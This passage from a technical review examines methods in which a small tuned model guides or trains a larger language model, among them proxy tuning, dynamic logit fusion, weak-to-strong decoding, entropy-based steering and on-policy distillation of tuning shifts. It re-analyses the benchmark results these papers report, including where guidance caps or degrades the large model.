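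This may be why the improvements were small. The largest gain Gan and colleagues report, 50%, is a relative increase from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100 on XSTest. On the full test sets, they compared BlendIn with nudging for three pairs on three benchmarks. GSM8K scores didn't change, and no score on the other two rose by more than two points. All the differences were within the margin of error.

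Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile. Gemma 2 9B with the Llama guide scored 10% on the XSTest sample and 90% on the full test, a difference far too large for sampling to explain. Llama 3.1 8B with the Qwen guide scored 29% on the full GSM8K test in BlendIn's main results, but 12% in a separate comparison with what appear to be the same settings. The case for BlendIn is therefore weak, although it rarely did worse than nudging.

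In one test, filtering the guide's tokens more strictly gave worse results than accepting all of the guidance or none. The program accepted the guide's token only if the large model also ranked it highly and the guide was the more confident of the two. With this filter, three pairs scored between 22% and 36% on TruthfulQA, compared with 43% to 51% for ordinary nudging and 40% and 58% for their large models alone. ThinkLogit had a similar result at half strength.

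### When the two models know different things

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that the guidance formula can also make the combined system perform worse than either the small or the large model alone when their pretrained knowledge differs greatly. The paper studies a small model on a personal device and a large model that the device can query but not train. Its tests cover language modelling, topic classification and question answering.

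Guidance can make the large model pick the wrong token even when it and the tuned guide would each pick the right one. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the large model and the tuned guide each give the right one a probability of 0.6, while the untuned guide gave it 0.8. The odds are 1.5, 1.5 and 4, respectively. With α at 1, the guided odds are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.56, which is a probability of 0.36, so the wrong token becomes the more likely choice.

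With two possible tokens, the combination gives the right token a lower probability than both the large model and the tuned guide exactly when the untuned guide gave it a higher probability than either. Tuning lowered the guide's score for the right token, and the formula applies the same reduction to the large model, which already gave that token a lower probability than the untuned guide did. This should be uncommon within a model family, because the larger model has usually learned most of what the smaller one has. It is more likely when the small model was trained on data that the large one was not.

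The remedy, Intermediate Proxy Tuning, uses a third model to guide the small model's training, so developers don't need access to the large one until they use the system. It improved accuracy by up to 5% and lowered perplexity by up to six points compared with ordinary guidance. Even with these gains, the large model might still do better with no guide.

### Training the guide with the large model in view

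An ordinary guide learns a task by itself and is then used in combination with other models. *CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the guide within the combination. Each training step runs all three models and combines their logits with Mitchell and colleagues' formula, in which a contrast weight multiplies the difference between the large model and the untuned guide. It then updates only the guide's weights to reduce the error of the combined prediction. *CPT* calls the contrast weight α, but it isn't the guidance weight.

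In the example above, ordinary training might leave the guide giving the right token a probability of 0.6, because that looks acceptable by itself. Training on the combined output shows that the combined probability is only 0.36. To raise it to 0.8, the guide has to learn to give the right token about 0.91.

In a study by He and colleagues, Llama 2 7B guided the 13B model on six tests. Ordinary guidance averaged 70.6%, the same as the guide alone, so the guide capped the result. Their method raised the average to 73.0%, compared with 76.5% for direct tuning. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary guidance lowered the 13B model's score from 53.8% to 50.2%, while their method raised it to 55.9%. However, the drop is only 11 questions out of 299 and may be due to chance.

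Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, found no such loss when they repeated the ARC-Challenge comparison with a fully tuned 7B guide. But they did find much larger losses in newer models. These are average scores over 11 tests, most of which require a choice between a few fixed answers:

| Guide and large model | Large model alone | Tuned guide alone | Ordinary guidance | He and colleagues' method | Directly tuned |
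|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |

Ordinary guidance did worse than the tuned guide alone in every row. For Qwen3, the three-model system also scored slightly lower than the large model alone. Training the guide as part of the combination closed about 90% of the gap to direct tuning for the same pair.

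The Qwen3 average hides severe losses on two tests. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the 14B model alone scored 84.9% and the tuned 8B model 85.0%, but with ordinary guidance the score fell to 69.3%. On CoPA, where the model identifies the likely cause or effect of an event, the two models scored 96.4% and 97.4% alone, but 86.2% with ordinary guidance. The tests have 1,043 and 500 questions, so chance can't explain the drops.

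About 69% of the sentences in the CoLA test are grammatical, so a model that always answered "yes" would get almost exactly the same score as the guided model. One possible explanation is that the untuned 14B model leans towards "yes" more than the untuned 8B model does. The formula adds that difference to the tuned guide's prediction, and a large enough difference can override the guide on most of the ungrammatical sentences. A guide trained as part of the combination can learn to correct for this difference.

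Xie, Wan and colleagues' method supports this explanation. An earlier training method by He and colleagues has to query the large model about every example, which is expensive when a company charges for access. The newer method queries it about only 1 to 2% of the examples and estimates its logits for the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from similar known ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If a prediction is too uncertain, the program queries the large model.

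This was about as accurate as querying every time, averaging 92.1% for Qwen3. On CoLA with Llama 2, the method still worked well with just two queries for 8,551 training examples. Two queries can't reveal in detail what a large model knows about grammar, but they may be enough to show roughly how far it leans towards one answer. This suggests that the guide mainly had to correct for a simple bias of that kind.

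Both groups found that the contrast weight should be about the same in training and in use. He and colleagues tested 100 combinations of the two weights, each between 0.2 and 2. On ARC-Challenge, a guide trained with a weight of 0.2 and used with a weight of 2 gave a score of 32.1%, more than 20 points below the large model alone. With both weights at 1, the score was 55.9%.

In the one-token example, the guide learned to give the right token a probability of 0.91 to offset one addition of the difference between the other two models. If the program adds that difference twice, the combined probability of the right token falls from 0.8 to 0.6. An operator who changes the guidance strength after this kind of training therefore loses part of the benefit. Ordinary guidance allows more freedom to adjust α, though no particular value is guaranteed to work.

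Xie, Wan and colleagues used a weight of 0.8 and recommend staying between 0.6 and 1.4, while He and colleagues recommend between 1.2 and 2. Xie, Wan and colleagues also found that very high values hurt even when they matched, perhaps because the guide learned to rely too heavily on the large model's noisy predictions.

The method was also tested on Qwen-Plus, a commercial model that could be queried but not trained. On a 275-question test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen-Plus alone scored 90.9%. A 1.7B guide raised this to 91.3%, which is one more correct answer, even though the guide scored only 80.7% by itself. A 14B guide raised it to 93.5%.

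### Why a guide from another family can still help

Guidance can work even when the two models were pretrained differently. In Hayase and colleagues' experiment, the OLMo 2 and Llama models had different developers, training data and vocabularies, yet the 1B OLMo 2 guide raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 21 points, to well above the guide's own score. Llama's prompt already included five worked examples showing how to set out an answer, so better formatting is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

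ThinkLogit's reasoning guide also improved models from three other families, but attempts to train a small model's shift into a model of a different generation have sometimes failed.

The results conflict less when we compare them on the same test. Gan and colleagues' guides from other families also raised GSM8K scores, often by more than OLMo 2 did. Their clearest losses came on TruthfulQA, which Hayase and colleagues didn't use. On AlpacaEval 2, the OLMo 2 guide capped Llama but could hardly have degraded it, since Llama alone won less than 1% of comparisons. The byte-level experiment therefore included no test on which the large model was already much better than its guide.

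The risk probably also depends on whether the small model has useful knowledge that the large one lacks, which may matter more than whether the two belong to the same family. An 8B model from one developer has probably learned most of what a 1B model from another has, even if they trained on different text, so the subtraction removes little that the large model lacks. The conditions in *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* are less favourable because the two models' knowledge differs greatly.

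Prior tuning could explain the Qwen3 losses. Llama 3.1 8B was only pretrained and had a lot to learn about following instructions, whereas Qwen3 14B already answered most questions correctly in the required form. The guide therefore had less to add, and an unhelpful difference between the two untuned models could do more damage. Prior tuning can't fully explain the losses with Qwen guides, however, because Gan and colleagues' larger Qwen model was only pretrained and still did worse with a Qwen guide.

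No experiment here changes only one of these factors. A useful experiment would apply the same guide and its untuned version to several large models of equal size but with different pretraining and tuning, and score each large model and the guide alone on every test.

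## Guiding at only some tokens, or with a changing weight

Guidance changes the large model's choice only when the weighted shift is larger than the large model's preference. A program that lowered α or switched the guide off at the right moments could therefore avoid some harmful changes and keep the useful ones. Nudging and BlendIn try to do this by using the guide only when the large model is uncertain. Four other methods use different rules, and they vary in how much of the guide's benefit they keep and how well they protect the large model's abilities.

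### Matching the distance the guide moved

Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, keep the usual formula but choose a new α for every token. Their method, dynamic logits fusion, assumes that tuning would have moved the large model's prediction as far as it moved the small model's. They measure distance by KL divergence, which depends on which prediction comes first, so they use it in both directions. At each token, the program picks the α that minimises

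> (KL(guided ‖ large) − KL(guide ‖ untuned guide))² + (KL(large ‖ guided) − KL(untuned guide ‖ guide))²

The method tries values of α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The search needs no extra forward passes, because only the combination of the three models' logits changes. With a 7B guide and a 13B large model, 1,000 questions took 166 seconds, compared with 158 for a fixed α and 60 for a directly tuned 13B model.

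Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and tuning raised the guide's probability for one of them from 0.90 to 0.99. If the large model gives that token 0.50, a fixed α of 1 raises it to 0.92, a much bigger change than the guide's own. The matching rule instead sets α to 0.4, which raises it only to 0.72.

But the rule doesn't account for whether the change is right. In the earlier harmful example, where tuning made the guide confidently wrong, the rule sets α to 0.9, and the right token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.39. The rule sets α to nearly the same value in the helpful example.

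Fan and colleagues used Llama 2 13B as the large model, with TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 2 7B as guides. They tuned a separate guide for each test, except for TruthfulQA, where they used ready-made chat models. The CNN/DailyMail test scores news summaries by how many pairs of adjacent words they share with human-written ones.

| Test | 13B alone | 1.1B guide alone | Guided by 1.1B, α = 1 | Guided by 1.1B, changing α | 7B guide alone | Guided by 7B, α = 1 | Guided by 7B, changing α | 13B directly tuned |
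|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 8.9 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Average | 29.9 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 47.8 |

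The averages here are calculated from the individual scores. The paper reports averages of 31.7 and 34.9 for the two systems with the 1.1B guide, but these don't match the individual scores in its own table.

The paper also reports that the method closes 72.9% of the gap with the 1.1B guide and 96.4% with the 7B guide. These figures are the guided average divided by the directly tuned average, and by that measure the 13B model closes 63% of the gap with no guide. By the definition used for the other experiments, the changing α closed 25% of the gap with the 1.1B guide and 90% with the 7B guide, while a fixed α of 1 closed about 1% and 81%. The gains it reports over fixed guidance, 6.5% and 3.8%, are also relative, and equal 4.3 and 1.7 test points.

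With the 7B guide, ordinary guidance was capped, averaging only 0.3 points more than the guide alone. Guidance with a changing α beat the guide by 2.0 points, closing just over half the gap between the guide and direct tuning. About half of that improvement came from TriviaQA, where the guided model beat full direct tuning, though LoRA scored higher than both, at 61.9.

The 13B model scored lower on TruthfulQA and MMLU with the 1.1B guide than without it, whether α was fixed or changing. A fixed α lowered its scores by 14.7 and 11.4 points respectively, and a changing α lowered them by 9.1 and 2.9.

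Fan and colleagues found that the changing weight also beat fixed weights of 0.5 and 1.5. In the GSM8K answer they plot, α swings between the bottom and the top of its range. They interpret the low points as steps that need the large model's own abilities and the high points as steps that need the guide's mathematics. Some of the swings are probably less meaningful, because where tuning hardly changed the guide's prediction, the shift is close to zero and every α gives almost the same result.

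The same search can also choose one of several guides at each token. On an abstract algebra question from MMLU, the guide trained on mathematics had the most influence, particularly in the first few steps, which looks sensible. But the overall scores were much worse. With four 7B guides available, the 13B model's TriviaQA score fell from about 36 without guidance to 22.5, even though one of the guides had been trained for TriviaQA and scored 52.1 by itself. Matching distances can set a guide's strength, but it seems to be a poor way to choose between guides.

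### Letting the guide write only the opening

Another approach has the guide write the start of the answer alone and the large model write the rest. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this weak-to-strong decoding. The researchers took the first 100 tokens of more than 700 good answers and compared each with nine openings written by a pretrained large model. The large model gave the good openings only middling probability, but answers that continued from them tended to be better. The rest of a good answer also became more predictable as the model was given more of it, with most of the change near the start.

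Their method works as follows:

1. The guide drafts up to 512 tokens of the answer.
2. The large model reads the draft in one pass, and the program records the probability it gives to each token.
3. The program takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over each run of six tokens and finds the first run where it reaches 0.8.
4. It cuts the draft there, and the large model writes the rest.

Averaging over six tokens stops a single easy word from triggering the handover. It also allows one less predictable token, since a probability of 0.34 still passes if the other five are each 0.95.

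Continuing guidance until the large model predicts the guide's text well should make the large model less likely to fall back into repetition, as Llama 2 did when guidance stopped after the first few tokens. This wouldn't suit every kind of guidance, because ThinkLogit worked better when the large model wrote the opening.

The guide, Pilot-3B, is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct after preference training on about 31,000 general prompts, deliberately excluding mathematics and code. By itself, it had a length-controlled win rate of 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 77.3% on GSM8K and 49.4% on HumanEval. The large models had only been pretrained.

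| Large model | AlpacaEval 2 alone | Guided | GSM8K alone | Guided | HumanEval alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5 | 20.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5 | 23.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.3 | 23.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

The method did no visible harm to mathematics or coding. The HumanEval gains are two to five problems, so they could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, every guided model did far better than it did alone, but the guide by itself won about twice as often as any of them. Adding a 70B model to the 3B guide roughly halved the guide's win rate, which is worse than capping the larger model at the guide's level.

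The likely reason is that a pretrained model writes everything after the handover. When Song and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 towards 0.8, or lengthened the run of tokens, the guide wrote more of each answer and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose sharply. They argue against leaving the whole answer to the guide because it is less capable. That is true on GSM8K, where the guide scores five points lower than the large models, but their figures contradict it on AlpacaEval 2.

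A good opening also doesn't guarantee a sound answer. In one published example, the guided Llama 3 70B divides a 4,500-metre swimming workout into neat sections. The main set is labelled "3000m", but its fifteen 100-metre swims total only 1,500 metres.

On GSM8K, the handover usually comes very early, so the guide has little chance to harm or help the output. When Pilot-3B guided the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Gemma's score rose only from 33.6% to 39.1%, still 38 points below Pilot-3B's own score.

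Song and colleagues don't compare their method with the guidance formula. Their closest baseline that acts on every token is ARGS, a weak baseline that won only 1.2% to 4.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A prompt containing sample answers did better, at 7.8% to 9.8%. Weak-to-strong decoding adds little or no time, taking 0.84 to 1.03 times as long per token as the large model alone.

### Steering where the large model is uncertain

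Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, let the guide act anywhere in the answer, but only where the large model's prediction has high entropy:

> entropy = −sum of (probability × log probability) over the whole vocabulary

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 1.1 when three tokens are equally likely. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. When entropy is above the threshold, the program takes the large model's ten most probable tokens and multiplies each one's probability by exp(β × value), where β has the same role as α. Otherwise, it leaves the large model's prediction unchanged.

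The values come from a value model, a network that reads the text so far and predicts how a reward model will score the finished answer. Earlier methods trained every prediction within an answer to match the final score, so the value model gave nearly the same number at every token after the first few. Hu and colleagues require only that the average prediction over the answer match the final score. They tested this by inserting "Banana elephant purple" halfway through answers. The new value models' predictions fell by 3 to 5 standard deviations at that point, while the old models' predictions fell by less than 2.

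They also found that choosing tokens by entropy worked better, at nearly every share of tokens steered, than choosing them at random, choosing them by the model's attention patterns, or guiding only the opening. Guiding only the opening was competitive on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but it fell behind on ordinary requests, where uncertain tokens are spread more evenly through the answer. This may be another reason why weak-to-strong decoding left the large models so far below their guide on AlpacaEval 2.

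The scores below come from a reward model and have no fixed scale, but higher is better. HEx-PHI contains harmful requests, and AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions. The value models here were the same size as the models they steered.

| Model and test | Pretrained model alone | Every token steered | Selected tokens steered | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, HEx-PHI | −10.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
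| Qwen3 4B, HEx-PHI | 3.7 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HEx-PHI | −23.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, AlpacaEval | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, AlpacaEval | 2.4 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval | −12.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

Steering fewer tokens made results slightly worse on harmful requests and improved the Qwen3 models' answers to ordinary ones. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens generally gave the best results across the experiments. Harmful requests required steering a larger share of tokens because the models' predictions were less certain on them.

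Raising the steering strength, β, lowered the Qwen3 models' AlpacaEval scores when every token was steered, but steering only the uncertain tokens allowed higher settings and better results. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) found the same pattern in a related method that steers a model away from a weaker reference. With a fixed strength, generated answers improved only at values from 0.2 to 0.3, because early changes compounded. Reducing the strength wherever the top token had a clear lead over the second preserved the gains at maximum strengths of 0.5 to 1.0.

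Hu and colleagues also tested guides smaller than the models they steered, using a 4B value model for Qwen3 8B and 14B and a 3B one for Llama 3.1 8B. They report strong alignment scores, often while steering even fewer tokens than in the same-size experiments. But the large models were at most 3.5 times the size of their guides, so these results are weak evidence for how well this works at ratios of 10 or 20, where guidance recovered the least in the reasoning experiments.

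In some cases the large model set the limit. With steering, pretrained Llama 3 models matched the official tuned versions on safety but stayed well behind on helpfulness. Without steering, 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences in their answers were repeats, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3. The value model only chooses among ten tokens proposed by the large model, so it can do little when those tokens are poor.

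It is unknown how much steering reduces capability, because none of the benchmarks separately measures mathematics, coding or general knowledge. They cover harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. A reward model grades them all, and GPT-4o checks some of the results. Steering also takes a lot of compute, because the value model has to score ten candidates for each steered token. With a value model of the same size, steering every token takes about ten times as much compute as normal generation, and steering 20% of them takes about twice as much.

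### Checking whether the guide is certain

A large model's uncertainty suggests that it needs help, but the guide may not be able to provide it, so *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also considers the guide's confidence. The guide comes from an earlier method, MARA, and has only 4 million parameters. It uses the large model's internal state to accept or reject the token that the large model proposes. After a rejection, the program moves on to the next most probable token.

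MARA consults this guide at every token, but Zhu and colleagues found that on most tokens its decision was close to a coin flip. Their method, TUSA, first calculates a score:

> score = (log 2 − entropy of the guide's decision) × rarity of the proposed token

The first factor is 0 when the guide is evenly split and 0.69 when it is certain. Rarity ranges from 0 to 1 and increases as fewer documents in a large text collection contain the token. The guide affects the output only if the score reaches a set multiple of the average over the last ten tokens.

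Suppose the multiple is 0.5 and the recent average is 0.1, so the score has to reach 0.05. If the guide's confidence in its decision about a word with a rarity of 0.8 is 90%, the score is 0.29 and the decision counts. If its confidence is only 60%, the score is 0.016 and the large model's choice stands. The large model's choice also stands when the guide's confidence is 90% but the word is "the", with a rarity of 0.05.

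Rarity is a crude measure of importance. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it scores low because it is very common, so a guide has to be unusually certain before it can act on it. Numerals also score low, so the guide seldom changes a figure. This probably helps protect the large model's arithmetic and facts, though Zhu and colleagues don't test it.

They tried the method on five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two reward models to compare the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won only if it was better on both and lost only if it was worse on both. The table shows wins minus losses against MARA, as a percentage of all answers, averaged over the five models. The first three tests consist mainly of harmful requests.

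| Test | Tokens where the guide had a say | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 60% | +12.4 | +1.0 | +6.9 |
| BeaverTails | 57% | +14.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 |
| HarmfulQA | 55% | +8.4 | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 45% | +4.4 | +5.3 | +4.9 |
| JustEval | 45% | +8.4 | +3.2 | +5.6 |

The paper presents this as an improvement in both safety and helpfulness, but the gains in helpfulness are much more consistent. On the three safety tests, the Mistral models became less harmless in eight of nine comparisons, by nearly 20 points in the worst case. The overall measure doesn't show when a model gains helpfulness but loses harmlessness, because it counts such results as ties. In that worst case, 415 of the 700 answers were ties. The Llama models mostly improved on both measures, so a gain in helpfulness doesn't always come with a loss in harmlessness.

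Overall, the method did better than the large models alone on every safety test, by 3 to 22 points. The choice of tokens also mattered, since guiding the same share of tokens chosen at random did 6 to 12 points worse on average.

The AlpacaEval and JustEval results compare the method with MARA, so they show that selective guidance does less damage than constant guidance, but they don't show that the large model kept all its ability. Zhu and colleagues also chose a different multiple for each model and test, ranging from 0.38 to 1.5. They used separate validation questions to choose it, which is fair, but a deployed system receives every kind of request and would need one setting for all of them. The method made 70% fewer calls to the guide, but this saved little time because the large model's own work took up 94% of the running time.

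### Raising the cap or limiting the damage

A rule that decides when to use the guide can, in principle, outperform both the large model alone and the guided model. Suppose an answer depends on 100 decisive tokens. The large model alone gets 80 right, the guided model gets 75 right, and at least one of them is right on 90. Choosing perfectly between them would get 90 right, while choosing at random would average 77.5. A rule therefore helps only to the extent that its signal predicts which of the two is right, and no switching rule can recover the ten tokens that both get wrong.

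The evidence that these rules limit damage is fairly good. Fan and colleagues' changing weight removed most of the loss on MMLU, and Song and colleagues' handover left GSM8K scores intact. The evidence that they raise the cap is much weaker. Only Fan and colleagues' 7B experiment shows a guided model clearly outscoring a guide that had capped it at a fixed α, and the improvement was 1.7 points. Hu and colleagues' value models and Zhu and colleagues' accept-or-reject network don't write answers, so neither guide has a score of its own to compare with the guided model's.

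None of the four papers tests its rule on the hardest cases of capping, such as the Llama 2 code guide. That guide usually wrote better code than the large model, so a useful rule would have to reduce the large model's contribution instead of the guide's. Three of the four rules do the opposite, because they use the large model alone whenever they switch the guide off.

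## Training the small model's shift into the large model

Steering a large model at decoding time requires running three models for every answer. In 2026, several groups instead used the difference between the tuned and untuned small models to train the large model, which can then run alone. *Proxy OPD* (2026) points out that this changes the large model's weights, unlike proxy-tuning. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about decoding-time guidance, but they show how much a larger model can learn from the difference between two small ones and whether it also acquires their limits.

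### How the training works

The model in training, here called the target, is usually larger than the guide but doesn't have to be. Training repeats three steps:

1. The target writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. The guide and the untuned guide read each answer, and at every position the program computes the tuning shift for a few likely next tokens.
3. The program adjusts the target's weights to make tokens with a positive shift more likely and tokens with a negative shift less likely. A KL penalty limits how far the target moves from its original predictions.

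This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from another model's scores of them. The ordinary form trains the target to copy the guide's probabilities. Suppose the target gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and tuning raised the guide's from 0.4 to 0.6. Copying the guide would lower the target's probability to 0.6. Training on the shift, with a penalty of strength 1, would raise it to 0.95.

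The guidance formula also gives 0.95 when α is 1. By the KL argument given earlier, this training would ideally produce the guided prediction at each token, and a penalty of strength 2 corresponds to an α of 0.5. Yu and colleagues compute the guided prediction explicitly and train the target to match it. Wu and colleagues credit each token with its own shift but not with the shifts that follow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* does the same in its method, Direct-OPD. Both methods therefore have the same weakness as token-by-token guidance.

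A trained target won't exactly reproduce a guided model, because these experiments stop after 80 to 300 updates, which may be too few for the target to learn the whole shift. The target may also learn a general habit from the shift and apply it where the shift itself would be unhelpful.

These studies mainly compare their training methods with imitation and reinforcement learning, not with combining the same models at decoding time, so we don't know whether training or combining works better. Yu and colleagues' setup would make this easy to test, since their training target is itself a guided model that could answer the test questions.

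### Which model to subtract

Ordinary distillation also compares two models, but it subtracts the target's log-probability instead of the untuned guide's. Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *On-Policy Delta Distillation* why this can reward mistakes. They scored a deliberately wrong answer saying that water cooled from 5°C to −5°C "changes into steam". The ordinary signal gave "into steam" a positive score, while the tuning shift gave it a negative one.

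Suppose a wrong word has a log-probability of −8 under the guide, −10 under the target and −5 under the untuned guide. The ordinary signal is −8 − (−10), or +2, which makes the wrong word more likely because its probability is even lower under the target than under the guide. The tuning shift is −8 − (−5), or −3, which makes the word less likely.

Heo and colleagues report that training on the shift beat ordinary distillation across mathematics, science and code. But in the setups they describe, the guide is larger than the target, such as a 4B guide for a 1.7B target, so the results can't show whether a small guide holds back a larger model.

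### Shifts from tuning and shifts from size

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published the most systematic of these experiments, which combined different guides, targets and references. The reference is the model they subtract from the guide. It is usually the untuned guide, but it can be any other model.

The table shows average scores over eight sets of competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The target was always Qwen3 8B, which scored 18.4 before training.

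| Guide | Reference | Reference alone | Guide alone | Trained 8B | Gain for 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B after RL | Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9 | 25.2 | 28.2 | +9.8 |
| Qwen3 4B after tuning on solutions | Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | 36.0 | 36.6 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 4B after RL | Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | 44.7 | 45.3 | +26.8 |
| Qwen3 4B after longer RL | Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | 50.1 | 46.6 | +28.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.8 | 33.7 | 43.1 | +24.6 |
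| Skywork 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 | +32.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9 | 17.8 | 21.9 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | 18.4 | 17.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 0.0 |

Shifts from reinforcement learning (RL) and from tuning on example solutions both helped a lot. In the last three rows, the guide and reference differ only in size, and the gains are 3.4 points or less. Wu and colleagues conclude that other models can learn from the shift that task training produces, but that a shift from a difference in size alone transfers weakly or not at all.

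Two of those last three rows are weak evidence, though, because Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B scored within two points of one another on these tests, which left hardly any difference in ability to transfer. The 4B and 1.7B models are the only same-generation pair with a substantial score gap due to size. With that pair, the target's gain was 38% of the gap, compared with 60% to 100% for the tuned guides.

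Yu and colleagues tried the same pair with the same 8B target and present the result as a success. Their target gained 4.7 points on four mathematics tests, and 6.0 when they replaced the 1.7B reference with a 0.6B one. Wu and colleagues' target gained 5.0 points on the same four tests, which are among the eight they used, so the two experiments agree closely. A shift from size alone has a real but small effect, whereas the RL shift from the 4B guide raised the same four scores by about 30 points.

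The two kinds of shift also favour different tokens. Yu and colleagues sorted the tokens in 200 solutions by role and looked at the 1% that each shift raised most. Planning tokens made up 8.6% of all tokens, but 15.7% of the top 1% for the RL shift and 12.6% for the size shift. The size shift put more weight on analysing the problem and carrying out the steps. This fits the decoding experiments on reasoning, where a small guide transferred checking behaviour more easily than the ability to get each step right.

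### How much the target could already do

Some of the largest gains may come from restoring an ability the target already had. Qwen3 models have a setting that lets them reason at length before answering. Yu and colleagues turned it off, and Wu and colleagues' nearly identical starting scores suggest that they did too. The setting greatly affects scores. Qwen3 4B scored 21.6 on AIME 2024 in Yu and colleagues' tests and 72.5 in the Direct-OPD experiments, which presumably left long reasoning on.

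Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. Their Qwen3 models sometimes improved abruptly during training even with long reasoning turned off, and they suspect that longer answers brought back some of the reasoning behaviour.

This makes another of Wu and colleagues' results easier to explain. They took two checkpoints of the 4B guide, after 500 and 1,200 steps of RL, and used only the difference between them. The guide improved by 5.4 points between these checkpoints, but the 8B target gained 25.0. Both checkpoints could already reason well, so their difference should contain little of the basic skill. It may have been enough to push the target back into a way of working it had already learned. This explanation can't be complete, because an earlier stretch of the same run, from step 100 to step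 500, improved the guide by a similar 4.8 points but the target by only 9.6.

### Whether the guide's score is a cap

Most of the targets trained with Qwen3 4B guides scored very close to their guides. The 8B model reached 36.6 with a guide that scored 36.0, and 45.3 with one that scored 44.7. This looks like capping, since the 8B model is twice the size of its guides but scored less than a point higher.

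But the untuned 4B and 8B models started almost level, at 17.8 and 18.4. If the 8B model had gained as much as the 4B guide did, it would have finished 0.6 points ahead of the guide, which is close to the actual result. The scores are therefore consistent with either a cap or a complete transfer between two equally good models. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues would have needed to train the 8B model directly with the same RL. A score of 55, for example, would have meant that the 4B guide held the 8B model back by about 10 points.

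Longer RL raised the guide's score from 44.7 to 50.1 but the target's only from 45.3 to 46.6, leaving the target 3.5 points behind. A cap at the guide's level can't explain this, because the target scored below that level. The target may have needed more than 80 updates, or the later improvements may have been harder to transfer.

Pairs in which the target started well ahead of the reference are more informative. Qwen3 8B started 17.7 points ahead of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and finished 9.3 points ahead of the tuned guide, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B. With the Skywork guide, a lead of 16.6 points shrank to 6.7. The target kept roughly 40 to 50% of its lead, so the guide's score was not a strict limit.

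The evidence on code is stronger. Qwen3 8B started at 54.2 on three programming tests, already above the DeepSeek guide's 49.4, and that guide's shift raised it to 63.3. The Qwen3 4B guide had much less improvement to transfer on these tests, because RL had raised its own score by only 0.8 points. Its shift raised the target's score by 2.3 points.

### Changing the target

Wu and colleagues then applied the same shifts to six targets. These are the scores after training:

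| Target | Before training | 1.7B RL guide, Qwen3 1.7B reference | 4B RL guide, Qwen3 4B reference | 4B RL guide, Qwen2.5 3B reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | 31.5 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 6.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.5 |

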